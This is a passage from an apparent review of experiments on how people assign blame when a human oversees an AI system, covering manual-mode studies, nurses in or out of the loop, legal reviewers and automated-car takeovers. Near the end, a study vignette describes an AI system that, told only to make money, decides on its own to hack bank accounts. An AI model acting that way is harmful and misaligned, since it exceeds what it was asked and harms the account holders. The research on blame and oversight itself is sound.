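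Turri also asked whether the person "had a moral responsibility" to act. In the evaluation story, the answers were almost the same whether acting was possible (5.32) or impossible (5.22), and Turri concludes that ordinary judgements of moral responsibility don't depend on having an alternative. That conclusion is probably too strong, because the question seems to ask about a duty, like the nurse's responsibility for the waiting room, and people can have a duty without being to blame for failing to carry it out. *Inability and Obligation in Moral Judgment* (Buckwalter and Turri, 2015) reports eight experiments in which people assigned moral obligations to those who could not meet them. Their judgements of blame, however, did depend on ability.

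In another version of the pond story, the man rescues the child and could not have done otherwise. Participants gave him almost as much credit (6.00) as a man who could have walked away (6.18). Turri interprets this as a difference between credit and blame. But the man who gets credit acted and the man who gets blame failed to act, so the result could equally reflect the asymmetry between acts and omissions that Fischer once defended.

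So lay people do not treat having an alternative as strictly necessary for blame. They mostly ignore the lack of one if it had nothing to do with why the person acted, as with Jones, but give it considerable weight if it explains the failure, as with the man whose brain prevented him from warning anyone. This is close to what Frankfurt proposed in place of the principle of alternative possibilities. The nurse with five seconds is much more like the man with the dog than like Jones.

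### The path model of blame

Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe proposed a model of how people arrive at such judgements in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). In their path model, the observer asks a series of questions, and the answer to one decides which comes next:

1. Has something happened that violates a norm?
2. Did a person cause it? If not, there is nobody to blame.
3. Did that person bring it about intentionally?
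4. If so, what were the person's reasons? Good reasons reduce blame and bad ones increase it.
5. If not, did the person have an obligation to prevent it? Without one, there is little or no blame.
6. If there was an obligation, did the person have the capacity to prevent it? Blame for unintended harm requires both.

Capacity includes being able to foresee the harm and physically able to stop it, so the last step covers much of what philosophers divide between the control condition and the epistemic condition. In experiments, Guglielmo and Malle (2017) let participants choose what to learn about a bad event. Participants tended to ask first about its cause, then about intention, and then about reasons or whether the person could have prevented it.

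An overseer's failure to act might reduce blame as early as the second step, because people tend to see inaction as less of a cause than action. They also often judge it less harshly. According to *Omission bias*, a replication of earlier experiments, Ritov and Baron argued that parents were reluctant to vaccinate because causing a child's death through side effects seemed worse to them than letting the child die of flu. The job of overseer increases blame, since it gives the nurse an obligation that a passing visitor lacks. Willemsen, Newen and Kaspar (2018), in *A new look at the attribution of moral responsibility*, argue that researchers have underestimated how much such social roles matter.

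The path model fits much of Turri's data. Participants thought that people who were unable to act were still obligated to, but blamed them less. This is consistent with the model, which treats obligation and capacity as separate questions. The model does not explain as well why participants who thought there was no chance of the person acting still assigned some blame. The case of the drugged Bill is also hard to reconcile with the model. If he did not shoot intentionally and could not have prevented the shooting, the model implies that whether he wanted Frank dead should not affect how much he is blamed.

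### Culpable control

The social psychologist Mark Alicke suggested in 2000 that people often begin with blame and adjust it afterwards. In his model of "culpable control", the process goes roughly like this:

1. Observers learn about a harm and the people connected with it.
2. They assess three kinds of control: whether the person acted on purpose, whether the act caused the outcome, and whether the person wanted or foresaw that outcome.
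3. Meanwhile they react to the harm, and to the person's motives and character, including features that have no bearing on control.
4. If the reaction is negative, they look for evidence that supports blame. They overestimate the person's control, or accept weaker evidence for it than they otherwise would.
5. They make allowances for excuses, but usually not enough.

Alicke's best-known story, from 1992, is about a young man who speeds home and has an accident. In one version he wants to hide an anniversary present for his parents, and in the other a vial of cocaine from them. Participants were more likely to name him as the main cause of the accident when he was hiding cocaine, although he drove the same way in both versions.

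In an earlier story by Alicke and Davis, Peter Garmess has no time to think, like the nurse with five seconds. He comes home, hears noises upstairs, gets his gun, sees a shadow move and fires, killing a man. Nobes and colleagues (2023) report that participants who read that the dead man was a burglar gave Garmess fairly low ratings, averaging 3.61 out of 10 for blame and 2.53 for punishment. Ratings were higher when the dead man was innocent. Garmess had the same control in both versions, but he was right about who was in the house only in the burglar version. Participants may have taken this as a sign that he had good grounds for his belief. If so, they were reasoning about what he knew, not looking for an excuse to blame him.

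According to *It's not what you did, it's what you could have done*, some researchers also explain inflated judgments of control without assuming any wish to blame. They think people are more likely to consider alternatives when an act is morally bad. Someone who hears about a theft readily imagines the thief not stealing, and so judges that the thief acted freely, but people rarely wonder whether a man who posted a letter could have chosen not to.

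Turri's pond story is a rough test of both explanations, because it compares a good and a bad outcome when the man could not have done otherwise. Participants were about equally willing to say that the man who left the child (2.90) and the rescuer (2.94) could have acted differently. If bad outcomes inflate perceived control, the first rating should have been higher. Participants were also less willing to say that the man who left the child *chose* what he did (3.28, against 4.49 for the rescuer). This is only weak evidence against culpable control, because the stories differ in other ways and "literally impossible" leaves little room for interpretation. A vaguer obstacle might have produced a different result.

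### An override that comes too late

Suppose an experimenter gives the no-button, five-second and unused-button cases to three groups of participants.

In the path model, the nurse has the same obligation in all three cases and never intends the death, so blame depends on capacity. The nurse has the capacity to prevent the death only in the unused-button case, so blame should be high in that case and about equally low in the other two. A button that comes too late should raise blame only if participants wrongly infer from it that the nurse had enough time to use it. Telling them plainly that nobody could have read the notes in five seconds should correct that mistake.

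If Alicke is right, participants who are upset about the death will look for signs that the nurse was in control. They will find few in the no-button case, but in the five-second case they can tell themselves that a better nurse would have been ready or would have pressed the button on a hunch. They should therefore blame a nurse with a useless button more than a nurse with no button. The nurse's character should also affect how much control participants see, even though the nurse has five seconds either way.

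| Change to the story | Path model | Culpable control |
|---|---|---|
| Add a button that comes too late | Little or no more blame | More blame, and more perceived control |
| Give the nurse enough time as well | Much more blame | More blame, but from a higher starting point |
| Make the harm worse | Perhaps more blame, but no more perceived capacity | More blame, and more perceived control |
| Make the nurse unlikeable | No more perceived capacity | More perceived control |
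| State plainly that there was no time | Removes any effect of the button | Reduces the effect, perhaps without removing it |

The first row alone is not enough to decide between the two models. If participants blame the nurse more when there is a useless button, they may have misjudged the time, or the button may have made it easy to picture the nurse saving the man. Wells and Gavanski's idea also allows for the second explanation, because pressing the button in time would have prevented the death. The two models differ most clearly in what they predict about perceived control when the harm or the nurse's character changes but the facts about time stay the same. An experimenter therefore has to ask participants what the nurse could have done as well as how much they blame the nurse. Even then, perceived control could rise after a worse outcome because participants thought about more alternatives,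 not because they wanted to blame the nurse.

Results also depend on which judgement the experimenter asks for. Martin and Cushman (2016) found that having a choice affects punishment and judgements of character differently, so results from games in which players punish each other with real money may not carry over to ratings of blame. If a story describes a car with a manual mode but omits whether the driver had time to use it, participants have to guess, and more blame for that driver would fit either model.

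## Experiments that add or remove the option to take control

A simple way to test whether an unused option increases blame is to tell two groups of people the same story about an AI system's mistake and mention a manual mode to only one group. Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, did this with stories about driving, surgery, radiology and investing. They conclude that people blame the human more if there was a manual mode, "even when agents lack the time or ability to actually exert control". They have good evidence that mentioning a manual mode raises blame, but it is much less clear that a manual mode the human could not use would do so, because the two versions of their stories seem to differ in more than whether there was a manual mode.

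### The manual-mode studies

Arnestad and colleagues first asked whether people want a manual mode. In *The Illusion of Control*, the physician Chuck Dinerstein (2024) describes how 97 Americans chose between two cars that could drive themselves without supervision. The cars were identical except that one had a manual override and cost 10% more. The autonomous mode had a better driving record than human drivers, reached destinations sooner and caused less wear. Most participants still wanted the manual mode, whether or not they already owned a car with autonomous features.

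Arnestad and colleagues take this as a sign of a "thirst for illusory control". That may be too harsh, because someone might want a steering wheel for a muddy field or a broken sensor, or because they like driving, without believing they could drive better than the car in an emergency. Nobody in the study had to pay the extra 10% either. But if a manual mode does expose its owner to blame, these participants were hypothetically choosing to pay more for a car that exposed them to it, probably without thinking about the blame.

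In the next study, 136 Norwegians read about someone who, in 2035, has bought a fully autonomous car that is safer than human drivers. The car accidentally swerves into traffic and hits another car, and the owner and the other driver are severely hurt. Half of the participants read that the car could only drive itself. The other half read that it also had a manual mode, but that the owner had chosen the autonomous one. Everyone then used 7-point scales to rate the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and their own anger at the owner. They also rated how far the owner and the manufacturer were each liable for the victims' losses.

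Participants condemned the owner more and considered the manufacturer less liable when the car had a manual mode. They still held the manufacturer more liable than the owner in both versions. The pattern was the same among people who owned cars with some autonomous features, such as Teslas.

Dinerstein reports the direction of these differences but not their size. With about 68 people reading each version, a study like this can reliably detect only differences of at least roughly half a standard deviation, and small studies that do find a difference tend to overestimate it. This is less of a worry because Arnestad and colleagues found the same pattern in three other fields, again with Norwegian participants. The last column of this table is a guess, based on the plots, at how long a person might have had to catch each mistake.

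| Field | The AI system's mistake | Harm | Time to catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | Swerved into traffic | Two drivers severely hurt | A second or two |
| Surgery | Took a healthy artery for a tumour and tried to remove it | The patient died | Seconds, perhaps minutes |
| Radiology | Took an early-stage tumour for healthy tissue | The patient eventually died | Days or weeks |
| Investing | Put all of a widow's money into one company | The company declared bankruptcy hours later, and she lost her fortune | A few hours at most |

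In each field, participants held the manufacturer or hospital more liable than the human operator, but a manual mode narrowed the gap. According to Arnestad and colleagues, it also reduced how much people blamed the AI system itself. A company that sells such systems could therefore reduce its own share of the blame by adding a manual mode, and the first study suggests it could charge customers extra for the feature.

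The stories differ widely in how much chance the human had to intervene. A radiologist with a manual mode could presumably have examined the scan, which makes that story close to the unused-button case. The car's owner is more like the nurse with five seconds, but the car story, as Dinerstein quotes it, doesn't specify how long the owner had or whether the owner saw the swerve coming. Arnestad and colleagues are surely right that people in self-driving cars often can't react in time. Their participants may not have thought of that, and may have blamed the owner because they pictured someone with a steering wheel and enough time to use it.

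### Causes and alternatives

The last study investigated why a manual mode increases blame. In it, 454 Americans read about a fully autonomous car that injures a child by mistake. Some read that the car had a manual override, and others that it did not. Some also read that the AI system was as likely as a human driver to make mistakes, and others that it was less likely.

Arnestad and colleagues measured two judgments that might connect the override to blame: how much participants thought the human caused the accident (perceived causation), and how much they thought it could have gone differently if the human had acted differently (counterfactual thinking). The override increased both, and participants who scored higher on either tended to blame the human more. Participants blamed the human even when the AI system was the safer driver. Arnestad and colleagues suggest that people may accept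 that a car is safer on average and still think its owner would have done better at that moment.

This fits Wells and Gavanski's finding that a choice seems more causal if a different choice would have prevented the harm. But it doesn't show that thinking about alternatives makes people blame more. The experimenters randomly assigned who read about an override, so the override caused the differences in all three ratings, but they didn't control who thought about alternatives. If Alicke's model of culpable control is right, participants who were angry about the injured child may have wanted to blame somebody and then rated the owner's causal role and alternatives in a way that justified it, which would produce the same correlations.

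### An option and a decision

In the car story, the owner with a manual mode "had chosen" the autonomous mode. Delegating a task is a way of exercising control over it, so this owner had the option to drive and also decided who would drive. The other owner had no such decision to make on that trip. When participants blame the owner with the manual mode more, they may be reacting to the option, the decision, or both.

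The decision could matter for several reasons:

- People may trace the crash back to it, as they trace a drunk driver's crash back to the bar.
- It gives participants something the owner did. An unused manual mode is only part of the background, whereas choosing the autonomous mode is an event that led to the crash.
- In a story only a few sentences long, readers tend to assume that every detail is there for a reason. A sentence about what the owner chose invites them to ask whether it was a good choice.

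The second reason fits the result of the last study fairly well. If participants counted the choice of mode as one of the causes of the accident, they would see the human as playing a larger causal role, as Arnestad and colleagues found, even if nobody believed that the owner could have grabbed the wheel in time. The rise in counterfactual thinking does not distinguish between the explanations, because "the owner could have taken over" and "the owner could have driven manually from the start" are both thoughts about how the accident might not have happened.

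Blaming the owner for this decision would be hard to justify. The story describes the car as safer than human drivers, so the owner chose the option less likely to hurt anyone, whereas the drunk driver chose the more dangerous one. If participants blamed the owner for delegating unwisely, a manual mode should matter less when the AI system is the better driver. The system's safety record should make little difference if they blamed the owner for delegating at all, or just for having the option. People still blamed the human when the AI system was safer, which is some evidence that they didn't object only to an unwise choice.

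This problem may affect the investing story less. A financial planner takes over the widow's account and leaves it to a stock-picking robot. If both versions include this detail, the planner delegates in both, and the manual mode adds only a way to take the work back. The result would then be better evidence about the option than the car result. Even so, a planner using a robot that nobody can override has little choice about how to use it, while a planner who could have picked the stocks personally has passed up an alternative.

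The distinction may matter little in practice for car owners. The owner usually chooses which mode the car is in, so one who pays for a manual mode and then lets the car drive can expect more blame after a crash, whichever explanation is right. But the distinction matters a lot for overseers at work. A hospital can assign a nurse to watch a triage tool that the nurse never chose to switch on. If the decision to delegate explains the manual-mode effect, the nurse might escape the extra blame, and some of it might go to the manager who switched the tool on.

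### Blame for using a driverless car

People can also be blamed when they use a machine they cannot take control of. In *Not in Control, but Liable?*, Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024) ran seven experiments with 2,668 participants in total. They compared the owner of a private driverless car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. In each case, the car injures a pedestrian in the same way, and the owner or passenger has no direct control over the driving.

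Participants held the users of both kinds of driverless car more responsible than the passenger in the ordinary taxi. The result was the same in China and South Korea, when participants imagined themselves or somebody else as the user, and when the user wasn't in the car. It therefore can't depend on participants thinking that the user might have taken the wheel.

The three researchers also examined why participants judged this way. Participants did not think that users of driverless cars had more control over the driving, but they did expect these users to foresee what could happen if they used such a car. People seemed to be responding to the epistemic condition and an earlier choice, without assuming that the control condition was met at the time of the accident.

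This makes it more plausible that the decision to let the car drive contributes to the manual-mode effect, but it doesn't prove it, because the passenger in the ordinary taxi also decided to let someone else drive. Only the ordinary taxi has a human driver who can be blamed, so Zhai and colleagues may have found that people blame the user when there is no driver to hold responsible. Both owners in Arnestad and colleagues' car story had bought an autonomous car, so this kind of blame should apply to both and can't by itself explain why people blamed the owner whose car had a manual mode more.

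### Nurses in, on and out of the loop

The conference abstract *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) reports two experiments with a triage tool much like the one in the emergency department. The tool misclassifies a patient, who dies a preventable death. Participants rated the moral responsibility of the tool, the nurse who operates it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

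In the first experiment, 260 people each read one of three versions, in which the nurse was in the loop, on the loop (intervening only when necessary) or out of the loop.

Participants rated the nurse in the loop and the nurse on the loop as almost equally responsible, and both as far more responsible than the nurse out of the loop. The gap was at least 1.39 standard deviations, which is very large for an experiment of this kind. If the ratings follow a bell curve, about 92% of people who read about a nurse in or on the loop rated the nurse above the average for the nurse out of the loop. Ratings of the IT staff and the board also changed by at least 0.73 standard deviations when the nurse was out of the loop. Participants presumably held them more responsible when no nurse could step in.

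These stories avoid much of the problem with the manual mode because the board commissioned the tool. A nurse who stands by while it runs hasn't necessarily decided to hand anything over to it. The large gap in blame between the nurse on the loop and the nurse out of the loop suggests that people can blame someone much more for having a means of intervening, even if that person did not choose the automated system.

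But the comparison still doesn't separate the option to take control from the ability to use it. Participants who read that the nurse intervenes "when necessary" had good reason to assume that the nurse had the time and information to save the patient. The comparison also changes the nurse's job. If the tool runs unsupervised, the nurse may seem to have no duty to watch it, and in Malle and colleagues' path model that alone would remove most of the blame. The experiment shows that people distinguish sharply between an overseer and a bystander, but not how they would judge an overseer who had only five seconds to intervene.

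The near-equal ratings for the nurse in the loop and the nurse on the loop may be more surprising, since the first approves the wrong classification and the second only lets it through. Baum and Laux argued that the two roles differ in kind, and research on omissions would lead us to expect more blame for approving a mistake than for failing to stop one. Participants seem to have treated the difference as unimportant. The public may therefore think a law that carefully separates the two roles draws too fine a distinction to matter for blame, although people could still catch more mistakes in one role than in the other.

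With roughly 87 people in each group, the experiment was likely to detect a difference only if it exceeded about 0.4 standard deviations, so it could have missed a slight tendency to blame the approving nurse more. A second, larger experiment found the same general pattern, so a big difference between the two roles is unlikely, at least in this story. The reason may be that both nurses have the same job, and people may consider only whether catching the mistake was part of it.

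### When the design is at fault

In the second experiment, 520 people read about the same three roles, but the hospital's system either met or failed Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions for meaningful human control. A system meets them if it tracks the relevant people's reasons and can be traced to someone who understands it.

When the system failed these conditions, people held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse and the tool hardly changed. They seem to have treated the bad design as an additional fault by someone else rather than an excuse for the nurse.

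The effect on the IT staff and the board was quite small, although the abstract describes it as pronounced. After allowing for the nurse's role, whether the system met the conditions accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% in ratings of the board, or differences of roughly 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. Taking the nurse out of the loop changed the nurse's rating by at least 1.39 standard deviations, much more than the quality of the design changed anyone's.

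Perhaps bad design shouldn't excuse the nurse here. If the ranking was visibly wrong, the nurse is equally at fault whether or not the designers did their job. But a tool that doesn't account for the reasons doctors care about may also make mistakes that are harder to spot, and if nobody understands the tool, nobody can warn the nurse about them. In that case bad design weakens the nurse's ability to intervene, and participants who ignore it blame the nurse too much. To test whether they do, an experimenter would have to state in the story how the design affected what the nurse could see.

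The two experiments are part of a larger project with 3,700 participants and further scenarios, which should show whether the pattern holds outside hospitals.

### A legal reviewer with less and less to do

A person can keep the power to approve or reject every decision while an AI system takes over more of the work. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three stories about a legal reviewer. In each story, the final recommendation underweights mitigating information, and the outcome is inappropriate.

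- **Low AI involvement.** The AI system searches for documents and organises information. The reviewer assesses the evidence independently and makes the recommendation.
- **Moderate involvement.** The AI system produces a recommendation and a rationale. The reviewer can inspect the evidence and revise or reject the recommendation.
- **High involvement.** The AI system does most of the analysis. The reviewer mainly checks for obvious procedural errors and then confirms the recommendation.

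Participants rated the reviewer and the AI system from 1 to 7, with 100 people reading each story. These are the mean ratings:

| AI involvement | Reviewer's responsibility | AI system's responsibility | Reviewer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.56 | 1.99 | 5.07 |
| Moderate | 4.44 | 3.22 | 3.94 |
| High | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.32 |

The reviewer's rating fell by 1.69 points, nearly two standard deviations, from the first story to the last. The stories change the AI system's functions, the reviewer's authority and the reviewer's opportunities to intervene all at once, and any of these changes could explain the fall. Liu and Li therefore warn against concluding from it that people blame an overseer less when the overseer has less chance to intervene.

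The largest drop, 1.12 points, came between the stories with low and moderate involvement. Losing an option probably doesn't explain it, because the reviewer in the moderate story could still inspect everything and reject the recommendation. But the stories also differed in who gave too little weight to the mitigating information. With low involvement it was the reviewer, and with moderate involvement it was the AI system, whose mistake the reviewer failed to correct. People may well blame someone more for making a mistake than for missing one, even if the person had the same power to prevent it in both cases.

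The smaller drop, 0.57 points, came between the moderate and high stories. This comparison is more relevant to overseers because the AI system makes the mistake in both stories, but the reviewer in the high story is much less able to catch it. However, the AI system also has a larger role in the high story, and the reviewer is only supposed to check procedure, so the reviewer may seem to have had no duty to weigh the mitigating information.

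The reviewer can formally withhold confirmation in every story, so none of the stories completely removes the option to take control. They show how far blame can drop while a person remains in the loop. The reviewer with hardly anything to do still scored 3.87, close to the middle of the scale.

The ratings of control are weaker evidence than they appear. They fell along with the ratings of responsibility, but participants were asked whether the reviewer could inspect, correct or override the AI system's work, which the stories had just told them. Liu and Li acknowledge that these ratings may show mainly that people had read carefully. They also asked participants how far the decision seemed to be the reviewer's own, and tested whether this sense of ownership affected perceived control or the other way round. Both versions of the statistical model explained the ratings of responsibility equally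 well (about 54% of the variation), so the data can't show which affected the other. The same problem makes it hard to say what produced the manual-mode effect in the study with the injured child.

The "responsibility" in the table is an average of answers about five different things: legal responsibility, accountability, blame, the duty to prevent errors and responsibility for confirming the recommendation. A reviewer can have a duty to prevent errors without being to blame for one, as Turri's participants seemed to recognise. People gave similar answers to all five questions, perhaps because they don't separate these ideas in practice or because nothing in the story prompted them to.

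Liu and Li began with 318 responses and can't say why 18 were left out or which story, if any, those people had read. The missing responses can't explain the main result, because even if all 18 people had read the story with high involvement and given the reviewer the maximum rating of 7, the average for that story would have risen only to about 4.35, still far below 5.56.

### Where the designs agree

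Across these experiments, people blame someone more when that person has a recognised way to intervene or does more of the work. The manual-mode studies found this in four fields, and the experiments with nurses found a very large effect in a story where the overseer had not commissioned the system. People also divide blame among several parties. They blame the manufacturer less when the system has a manual mode, and they blame the IT staff and the board more when the system is badly designed.

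The results for the AI system are less consistent. A manual mode reduced how much people blamed it, but the nurse's place in the loop made no difference to its rating. These two results are hard to reconcile, although the effect of a manual mode on blame for the AI system may be too small for an experiment with 260 people to detect. The AI system's responsibility more than doubled as it took over the legal reviewer's work, which is easy to understand because it was doing more.

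None of the designs isolates the effect of an option that comes too late. Arnestad and colleagues changed the option and the decision to delegate at the same time, at least in the car story. The loop experiments also changed the nurse's apparent ability and perhaps the nurse's duties, and Liu and Li changed the reviewer's whole job. These studies therefore don't prove that people blame someone for having a useless option, though the claim is plausible. Other researchers have tested more directly whether ability matters by telling participants about crashes that the driver could not reasonably have avoided.

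### Separating the option, the ability and the choice

Liu and Li recommend that future experiments vary a reviewer's power to inspect, reject or revise a recommendation separately from what the AI system does. The triage cases could be adapted to do this, and to vary the choice to delegate separately too.

In half of the stories, the hospital switches on the triage tool before the nurse arrives. In the other half, the nurse decides at the start of the shift to use the tool instead of ordering the queue by hand, and can't reverse that decision until the shift ends. Within each half, the nurse has no override button, a button that locks five seconds after each ranking appears, or a button that works for as long as the patient is waiting. That makes six stories, and three comparisons between them would answer the main questions:

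| Question | One group reads | Another group reads |
|---|---|---|
| Does a useless option increase blame? | Hospital starts the tool, no button | Hospital starts the tool, button locks after five seconds |
| Does the ability to intervene increase blame? | Hospital starts the tool, button locks after five seconds | Hospital starts the tool, button works throughout |
| Does choosing to delegate increase blame? | Hospital starts the tool, no button | Nurse starts the tool, no button |

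The remaining two stories, in which the nurse starts the tool and has one of the buttons, would show whether the effects add together. They might not, because people may care that the nurse chose the tool only if the nurse could also have corrected it later.

Everything except the button has to stay the same. In every version, the nurse should have a duty to watch the queue and report problems, because otherwise the button might increase blame by making the nurse seem more like an overseer. The nurse should also glance at each ranking and think it looks right. If the nurse with the working button noticed the patient's falling blood pressure and ignored it, participants might be blaming the nurse for indifference rather than for failing to use the button.

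The stories would have to say explicitly that nobody could read the notes in five seconds, and the experimenters would have to check that participants understood this. They could follow *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, which asked participants to rate both how responsible a driver was and whether the driver could have taken control successfully. The experimenters could then see whether people blame the nurse with the useless button because they think the nurse had time, or despite accepting that there was none. Simply discarding everyone who gets the question about time wrong would be a mistake, because those participants are part of the result if a useless button leads people to overestimate what the nurse could do.

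Such an experiment would need about 390 people to read each story, or some 2,350 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two of the stories. Zhai and colleagues recruited more people than that for their seven experiments on driverless cars.

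## Experiments that vary whether the human could have prevented the harm

Experiments can also keep the override and vary how able the person is to use it. If blame depends on that ability, a driver who had little chance of taking over in time should be blamed less than one who was ready. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* tested this with cars that drive themselves most of the time but need a driver to supervise and take over on request.

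### Five failed takeovers

Niek Beckers and colleagues gave each of 250 people one of five stories about a driver called Robyn. The car drives without trouble for a long time, then meets a situation it can't handle and asks Robyn to take over immediately. Robyn fails to do so, and the car crashes. The stories differ in what Robyn was doing beforehand:

- watching the car and the road
- looking for a podcast, for a few seconds
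- thinking about dinner, for a few seconds
- reading news articles, for a few minutes
- daydreaming about a holiday

Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how aware Robyn was of the situation, whether Robyn could take control successfully, and how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were for the accident.

Participants understood that distraction makes it harder to act. They rated a distracted Robyn at least 30 points less aware than an attentive one, and the less aware they thought Robyn was, the less able to take control they judged Robyn to be. But perceived ability hardly affected responsibility. When participants rated a driver 10 points more able, they assigned that driver only 0.7 points more responsibility, a difference that could easily be chance. The plausible range goes up to 2.3 points, so the study is unlikely to have missed a large effect.

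Responsibility didn't shift to the car or the manufacturer either. The car was rated about 65 points below Robyn and the manufacturer about 56 points below her, and these gaps stayed much the same however distracted Robyn was. Beckers and colleagues conclude that drivers get most of the blame for crashes they had little ability to prevent.

The wording of the question may explain part of this. Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was, and meant the word to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. Someone who thinks that watching the road was Robyn's job can give a high rating without considering whether Robyn had time to react. Turri's participants similarly thought that people had duties they couldn't carry out. Many of the comments in Beckers's study fit this reading. Participants wrote that Robyn was supposed to supervise the car, had chosen to drive such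 a car, or should have known from the manual what it required. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react held Robyn less responsible.

### Whether the distraction is itself the fault

One could defend these participants by arguing that Robyn could barely take over because Robyn had stopped paying attention, so the lack of ability is no more of an excuse than a drunk driver's.

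Participants judged Robyn about as harshly when her mind wandered as when she chose to look away. The estimated difference was about 4 points and may be due to chance. This counts against the defence if it relies on people tracing the crash back to a bad choice, but people may think, like Hart, that "I just didn't think" is a poor excuse too. Beckers and colleagues also doubt that everybody took in whether the distraction was chosen, since participants gave similar reasons in both kinds of story.

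The attentive Robyn did nothing wrong before the car asked for help. Participants rated this Robyn at least 10 points less responsible than the distracted ones, although the margin of error extends almost to no difference. So they probably counted distraction as a fault. But the attentive Robyn's rating was still roughly 70 in the statistical model's estimates, far higher than the car's or its manufacturer's.

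Participants thought the attentive Robyn was fairly able to take over, so this result isn't clearly a case of blame without ability. A driver who is watching the road and doesn't take a decent chance to avoid a crash may seem to have no excuse. The distracted Robyn was less able to take over, but was already at fault for being distracted. If people do blame a driver less for being unable to act, they could also blame Robyn more for being distracted, and the two effects could cancel out, giving much the same ratings. The statistical model is meant to separate these effects, but it relies on each participant's own estimate of Robyn's ability rather than on a level of ability assigned by the experimenters.

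The study has no story in which Robyn watches the road throughout and gets half a second's warning. The paper's full title describes crashes that drivers "cannot reasonably avoid", but none of the stories included this claim. The claim comes from research on how badly people monitor automation, which participants didn't hear about, and 137 of the 250 had never driven a partly automated car. Beckers and colleagues say it is an open question whether telling people about that research would change their ratings.

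People seem to blame drivers less when the driving situation is difficult. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, gave 317 people stories in which a driver, human or machine, makes a mistake and crashes. Average blame was 73 out of 100 in simple situations, 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. These drivers weren't supervising anything, and complex situations differ from simple ones in many ways. Still, the 26-point drop suggests that people consider a driver's ability to avoid the crash when they assign blame.

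The nurse who had only five seconds was hindered by a setting in the hospital's software. That obstacle is more like a difficult road than a wandering mind, because the nurse did nothing to cause it. Based on these two studies, people might excuse the nurse more readily than they excused Robyn, provided they understood how short five seconds was.

### When the driver and the car both get it wrong

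In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and six colleagues studied cars with two drivers: a main driver who steers and a standby driver who is supposed to correct the main driver's errors. Either driver can be a human or a machine. A car with a machine driving and a human on standby resembles Tesla's Autopilot, and one with a human driving and a machine on standby resembles Toyota's Guardian.

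In a "missed intervention", the main driver stays on a course that will kill a pedestrian, and the standby driver fails to swerve. Both have made a mistake. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how far each caused the death, and Awad and Levine combined the answers into a score out of 100. The machine scored lower when it shared the car with a human:

| Study | Machine's role | Score with a human in the other role | Score with no human |
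|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main driver | 57.2 | 68.0 (two machines) |
| 1 | Standby driver | 53.4 | 68.0 (two machines) |
| 2 | Main driver | 59.5 | 75.6 (one machine, driving alone) |
| 2 | Standby driver | 48.5 | 75.6 (one machine, driving alone) |

Study 1 is the better test. Study 2 makes its comparison with a fully automated car, which also changes the number of drivers, and people may blame each party less when there are more of them. Study 1 has two drivers who take the same actions in every condition, yet people blame the machine 11 to 15 points less when its partner is human.

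The human scored about 17 points higher than the machine in both studies, but the gap shrank in later ones. It was 10.7 points when Awad and Levine presented the crash as a realistic newspaper article, and 2.6 when they gave the same articles to a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. They rightly stress that 33 of the 40 demographic groups they compared blamed the human more, but 2.6 points out of 100 is a small difference. The first four studies used volunteers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and the drop from 10.7 is too large to be due to chance. The finding that people blame the human more still holds, but the large early estimates probably don't describe the public.

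Whether somebody was driving or on standby made little consistent difference. Depending on the study, the standby driver scored from 7 points lower to 2 points higher than the person driving. So participants didn't single out whoever had the last chance to prevent the death, which is surprising if people blame overseers mainly because they could have stepped in.

### Missed and bad interventions

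A standby driver can also do harm by taking control. In a "bad intervention", the main driver is on a safe course, and the standby driver takes over and swerves into a pedestrian. Only the standby driver has made a mistake, and participants blamed that driver far more than the main driver, by about 64 points in Study 1. Whether the mistaken driver was a human or a machine made no reliable difference.

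These two kinds of story are close to the misused-button and unused-button cases. For a human on standby, the estimates from Study 1 add up to a score of about 85 for a bad intervention and about 76 for a missed one. People seem to judge a wrong use of control somewhat more harshly than a failure to use it, as research on omissions would suggest. But there is a second driver to share the blame only after a missed intervention, which could account for the whole difference.

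The tendency to blame the machine less than the human may depend on one of them supervising the other. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 people on humans and machines that act independently, in driving, medicine and military decisions. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines similarly. In the third study, the more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. If nobody is in charge of the machine, people apparently hold it to the same standard as a person. The evidence that supervision matters here comes only from comparing separate studies, though, and the gap to be explained may be as small as 2.6 points.

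### The same act by a human and by an AI system

Another way to find out whether people judge humans differently is to have the human and the AI system trade places. Carro and Lagnado did this with their story about hacking bank accounts. In the original versions, a user instructs an AI system. In the swapped versions, the AI system instructs a person, who does the hacking without help. The instruction is either to make money by hacking or just to make money, in which case whoever receives it decides to hack. These are the mean ratings of blame, out of 100:

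| What happens | Human | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Human tells AI system to hack, and it does | 87 | 47 |
| AI system tells human to hack, and the human does | 87 | 57 |
| Human tells AI system to make money, and it decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| AI system tells human to make money, and the human decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

When the instruction is to hack, the human gets a blame score of 87 for either giving the order or carrying it out. When the instruction is only to make money, whoever decides to hack gets most of the blame. But a human who decides to hack gets 20 points more blame than an AI system that does, and a human who gives the instruction to make money gets 24 points more than an AI system that gives it.

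Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see AI systems as less autonomous than humans. A person whom an AI system tells to rob a bank can refuse, but people may assume that an AI system given the same order has to obey. That would be a judgement about the ability to do otherwise. It explains the first two rows well but the last two less well, because there the AI system picks the crime itself without being ordered to. The comparison is also weakened because Carro and Lagnado ran the swapped versions as a separate study with different recruits, so participants were not randomly assigned to the original or swapped stories.

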